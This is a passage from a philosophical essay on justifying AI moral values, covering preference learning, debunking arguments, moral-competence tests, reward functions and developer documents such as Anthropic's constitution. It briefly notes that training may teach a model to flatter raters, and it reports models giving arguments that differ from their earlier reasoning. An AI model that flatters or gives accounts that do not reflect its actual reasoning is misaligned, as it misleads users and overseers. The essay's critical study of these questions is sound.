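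The argument works well against thieves who rely on other people's honesty, but less clearly against a Space Cannibal. He may reasonably believe that he could still kill for fun if everyone else did, since nearly everyone around him already does. Kim and colleagues have other principles that might rule out his killing, including one about respecting autonomy. But a sceptic will ask what justifies those principles too, and may doubt that anyone has derived respect for a stranger's autonomy from logic.

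Other designers have assumed a general framework and used data to fill in the details. For instance, they assume each person has a utility function, which ranks every possible outcome on a single scale, and have the machine estimate it. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that this "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it". Someone who picks one of two answers may be expressing a deep commitment or a passing whim, or may have misunderstood the question, and the record of the choice looks the same in each case. Spizzirri also considers the assumption that human values form a utility function to be a normative commitment presented as a technical convenience.

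Whether people's preferences fit on a single scale is at least partly a question for psychologists, but the premise that a machine *ought* to satisfy those preferences is more clearly normative. Spizzirri is right that this premise does not come from the data, but every argument for a value needs a normative premise, and it helps to state it where people can examine it. Spizzirri proposes keeping a machine's values open to revision. This would let people correct mistakes, but they would still need a standard for telling a correction from a new mistake.

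### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to starting from preferences for a different reason. A preference, in the sense economists use, is a ranking of one option above another, and people usually have reasons for their rankings. A woman may like one film because it is beautiful and another because it is funny, and have no settled preference between them until she has to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people first evaluate their options in several ways, then weigh these evaluations against each other as far as they can, and only then decide.

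If this is how people choose, a machine that learns only the final rankings will lack the information to extend them to new cases. Suppose it has learned that a man prefers not to eat at a certain restaurant. If he dislikes the food, the machine may recommend another branch with a different cook, but it should not if he objects to how the owner treats the staff. His reasons also give other people something to criticise, which a bare ranking does not. The woman who condemns the tormentor can cite the stranger's pain as her justification, which a machine would miss if it had learned only that she ranks kindness above cruelty.

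This again raises the question of whether her reasons are good. A machine that accurately records that people condemn cruelty because of the victim's pain has learned another fact about people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake in these standards should negotiate and agree on them. This is attractive for practical reasons, since people who disagree about morality can still agree on what an assistant may do. But the agreed standards have authority only if fair agreements ought to count, and they may leave out anyone who could not negotiate.

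### Training and evolution

A language model is a program that learns from an enormous number of examples to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train it further by having people compare its answers and adjusting it to produce more of the kind those people prefer. So if a model writes that hurting a stranger for fun is wrong, a fairly good explanation is that many people have written similar things and other people approved when the model wrote them. That explanation does not mention whether hurting a stranger for fun is wrong.

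A debunking argument also needs the premise that this process does not track the truth. A developer can reward a model for condemning cruelty because he believes that cruelty is wrong, whereas natural selection, which Street compares to winds and tides, could not favour a trait because it was morally right.

If the maker of Joyce's pill had checked who lost at Waterloo before choosing which belief to put in it, someone who learned this could reasonably go on believing that Napoleon lost. Developers who train a model to do arithmetic can likewise check the sums. When they train it on moral questions, they can rely only on their own and other people's moral judgements, and Street would say that natural selection shaped those too. Careful training cannot make the model's moral answers more reliable than these judgements, just as careful work by Goldman's accountant cannot make a total more reliable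 than the figures. A model might detect contradictions that its trainers had missed, but resolving them would require some moral premise.

Training can also miss what the trainers are aiming at. If people reward the answers they like, training tracks what they like, and a model may learn to flatter them. Similarly, a child who has learned to say whatever pleases her parents may say true things about cruelty, but only because her parents happen to be right and to like hearing such things.

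All this assumes that a model has values to justify. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine debunking arguments about whether language models have minds. They discuss minds rather than values, but their analysis is useful here. Some of these arguments hold that a model's training fully explains its behaviour, so there is no need to suppose that it believes or understands anything. They argue that this works only if explaining behaviour by training competes with explaining it by beliefs and understanding, and is the better explanation. Often the two do not compete. For example, a model might have learned to predict text partly by learning to add, since addition gives the right answer after "2 + 2 =".

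They think the argument is stronger against reports of conscious experience, because a model that has read many such reports could produce more of them without experiencing anything. By the same reasoning, a model's description of horror at cruelty is poor evidence that it feels horror. But the model may still respond to the fact that someone is in pain and treat that as a reason against an act. Grzankowski and colleagues allow that people can sometimes attribute beliefs and desires to models in an undemanding sense. If even that is wrong, a model has no moral beliefs for training to justify or undermine, although there may still be good grounds for the sentences it produces.

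### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Turri's two jurors both had good evidence that the defendant was guilty, but only one believed it because of the evidence. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) describes a similar distinction that Haas and colleagues drew for machines earlier that year. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. Haas and colleagues also identify a "facsimile problem": nothing in the design of language models guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the moral reasoning the answer seems to express. They recommend tests that try to expose an imitation.

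Henselmans and colleagues devised such a test. They gave nine models 200 difficult dilemmas and classified each model's argument by type, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule. They then asked questions designed to expose the weak points of that type. Two of the nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged whether all the replies, including their own, were believable, relevant and sufficient, and human reviewers settled some of their disagreements. The models generally defended their arguments well, and their most common failure was giving insufficient grounds.

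The researchers also compared the models' final answers with their earlier reasoning, where they could examine it. In every such model, the two relied on different types of argument in at least 20 per cent of the dilemmas. The argument a model gives its readers may therefore not be the one that led to its answer, which is what Haidt suspected of people. This does not prove that the final answers were rationalisations, because someone can have several good arguments for one conclusion.

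A perfect score on the test would not show that a model's values were correct. Henselmans and colleagues designed the test so that people with different moral views could use it, and a Cannibal with a well-organised defence of killing might do very well. The test could help to show that a model has reasons and can respond to criticism, but the critic still has to judge the premises behind those reasons.

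### Moral judgements without human labels

It would be more impressive if models arrived at sound moral judgements without anyone teaching them which to make. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, looked for such judgements in four models that had been trained to predict text but not trained further on human feedback. Their method labels a few moral claims "true" or "false" at random, then keeps revising the labels to improve their score. Labels score well if the model can predict each one from the others, and badly if they contradict one another.

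On a sample of 2,024 everyday moral claims, the resulting labels were at least 81 per cent accurate for every model, better than chatbots given the usual further training. On questions about common-sense morality, one model improved from 67 to 96 per cent, but it reached only 60 per cent on questions about which of two events was more pleasant. The method also reduced how often models denied rights to particular groups of people, from about 12 per cent to about 4 per cent.

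Alizadeh and colleagues found that a search for coherence can recover the moral opinions common in human writing. The models had learned from such writing, and "accurate" labels were those that agreed with human judgements. That finding is narrower than their conclusion that the method brought out a capacity for moral reasoning the models already had. The search resembles reflective equilibrium without a person doing the reflecting, and it has the same weakness. If the models had learned from a library of Cannibal literature, the most coherent labels would probably have been Cannibal ones.

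The agreement also doesn't give people much independent support for their values. The agreement of C. I. Lewis's witnesses counted as evidence because they had not copied from one another, whereas a language model has learned from many of the people it agrees with.

### Cake or death

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns a policy that earns as much reward as possible. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue that the reward function supplies the standard for calling such an agent's behaviour justified. A policy is justified by that standard if it earns the greatest total reward, and a single action is justified if it belongs to such a policy. For the action to be *morally* justified, the reward function has to represent morality.

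They apply this to an example by Abel and colleagues. An agent does not know whether the ethical thing is to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical. The agent can also ask a companion which is the case. Suppose that both possibilities are equally likely, that the wrong act earns nothing and that asking is free. The expected rewards are then:

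- Bake the cake: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- Kill the people: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5
- Ask first, then act accordingly: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Abel and colleagues call the policy of asking the companion first "sensible". Knoks and Slavkovik point out that, under this reward function, killing three people is morally right whenever the companion says so. The agent has made no mistake by its own standard. Anyone who objects must object to the reward values, and the agent's skill at earning reward does not justify them.

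Knoks and Slavkovik also doubt that a single number can represent moral reasons. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to save a drowning child does the right thing, but the promise still gives her a reason to apologise. If an agent adds everything up into one reward, it loses track of the promise. When asked to justify what it did, it may be able to say only that "it maximized the reward". Like the remark "my parents brought me up to think so", this explains the choice but does little to show whether it was right.

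### An ethics of its own

Perhaps a machine could do better if its values were its own. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, distinguishes "AI's own ethics" from principles that designers impose, and proposes three conditions for having it:

- The machine can work out which moral principles to follow, as well as apply principles that someone has given it.
- It intends to do what is right according to principles it has worked out.
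- It can examine those principles and revise them when it finds inconsistencies.

Lu thinks current language models fail the first condition because they produce moral judgements by predicting the next piece of text. This argument is weak if Grzankowski and colleagues are right that predicting text may involve reasoning. Most people would also have trouble showing that they had derived their principles without help from their upbringing.

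Lu supports the proposal by comparing two programs. Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching huge numbers of moves and scoring them with rules that people had written. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, learned from experience and found strategies that professional players later studied and adopted. Observers were much more willing to say that AlphaGo understood its game. Lu suggests that a machine might similarly develop moral principles that nobody had taught it and that people could learn from.

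However, people regard AlphaGo's strange moves as insights because they win games, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. If a machine proposed a new moral principle, there would be no agreed test of whether it was right. People could ask whether the principle explained their other judgements or exposed a confusion in them, but a machine with very different values might reject those judgements. Street and the realists would disagree about such a machine, as they do about Caligula, but both would deny that its principles were right just because it had worked them out for itself.

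### What developers say

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. An earlier version, from 2023, borrowed principles from sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

The new document does not say what ultimately justifies these values. It uses words such as "good" and "ethical" to mean whatever people ordinarily mean by them, and leaves open whether ethics is objective, depends on culture or is partly confused. According to the document, Claude can try to be good without settling this, as people do. That is reasonable as practical advice.

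The constitution's method for thinking about ethics is close to reflective equilibrium, since Claude is supposed to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other. As a safeguard, if Claude reaches a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share, such as opposition to murder and torture, it should take this as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. It may explore unusual moral views in discussion, but it should normally act in conventional ways.

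This rule would stop a machine from reasoning its way to the values of a coherent Caligula. It is a good safeguard if the shared values are mostly sound, but in a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, it might have led a machine to distrust the argument for abolition.

The writers also recognise that training on the document helps to produce Claude's agreement with it, so they say they do not treat this agreement as strong evidence that they got things right. They are correct, because if the training would have produced agreement with a bad document too, the agreement is weak evidence that this one is good. The woman who condemns cruelty can draw the same conclusion about agreeing with her parents. In both cases, any better support has to come from the reasons, such as what the stranger suffers.

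OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. In August 2025 the company reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how models should behave and had compared their views with the document. It adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and declined others. The answers showed only what people thought, so OpenAI needed a further standard to decide which to follow. It could defend consulting the public by arguing that people should have a say in technology that affects them, which would be a good reason even if many of their opinions were mistaken.
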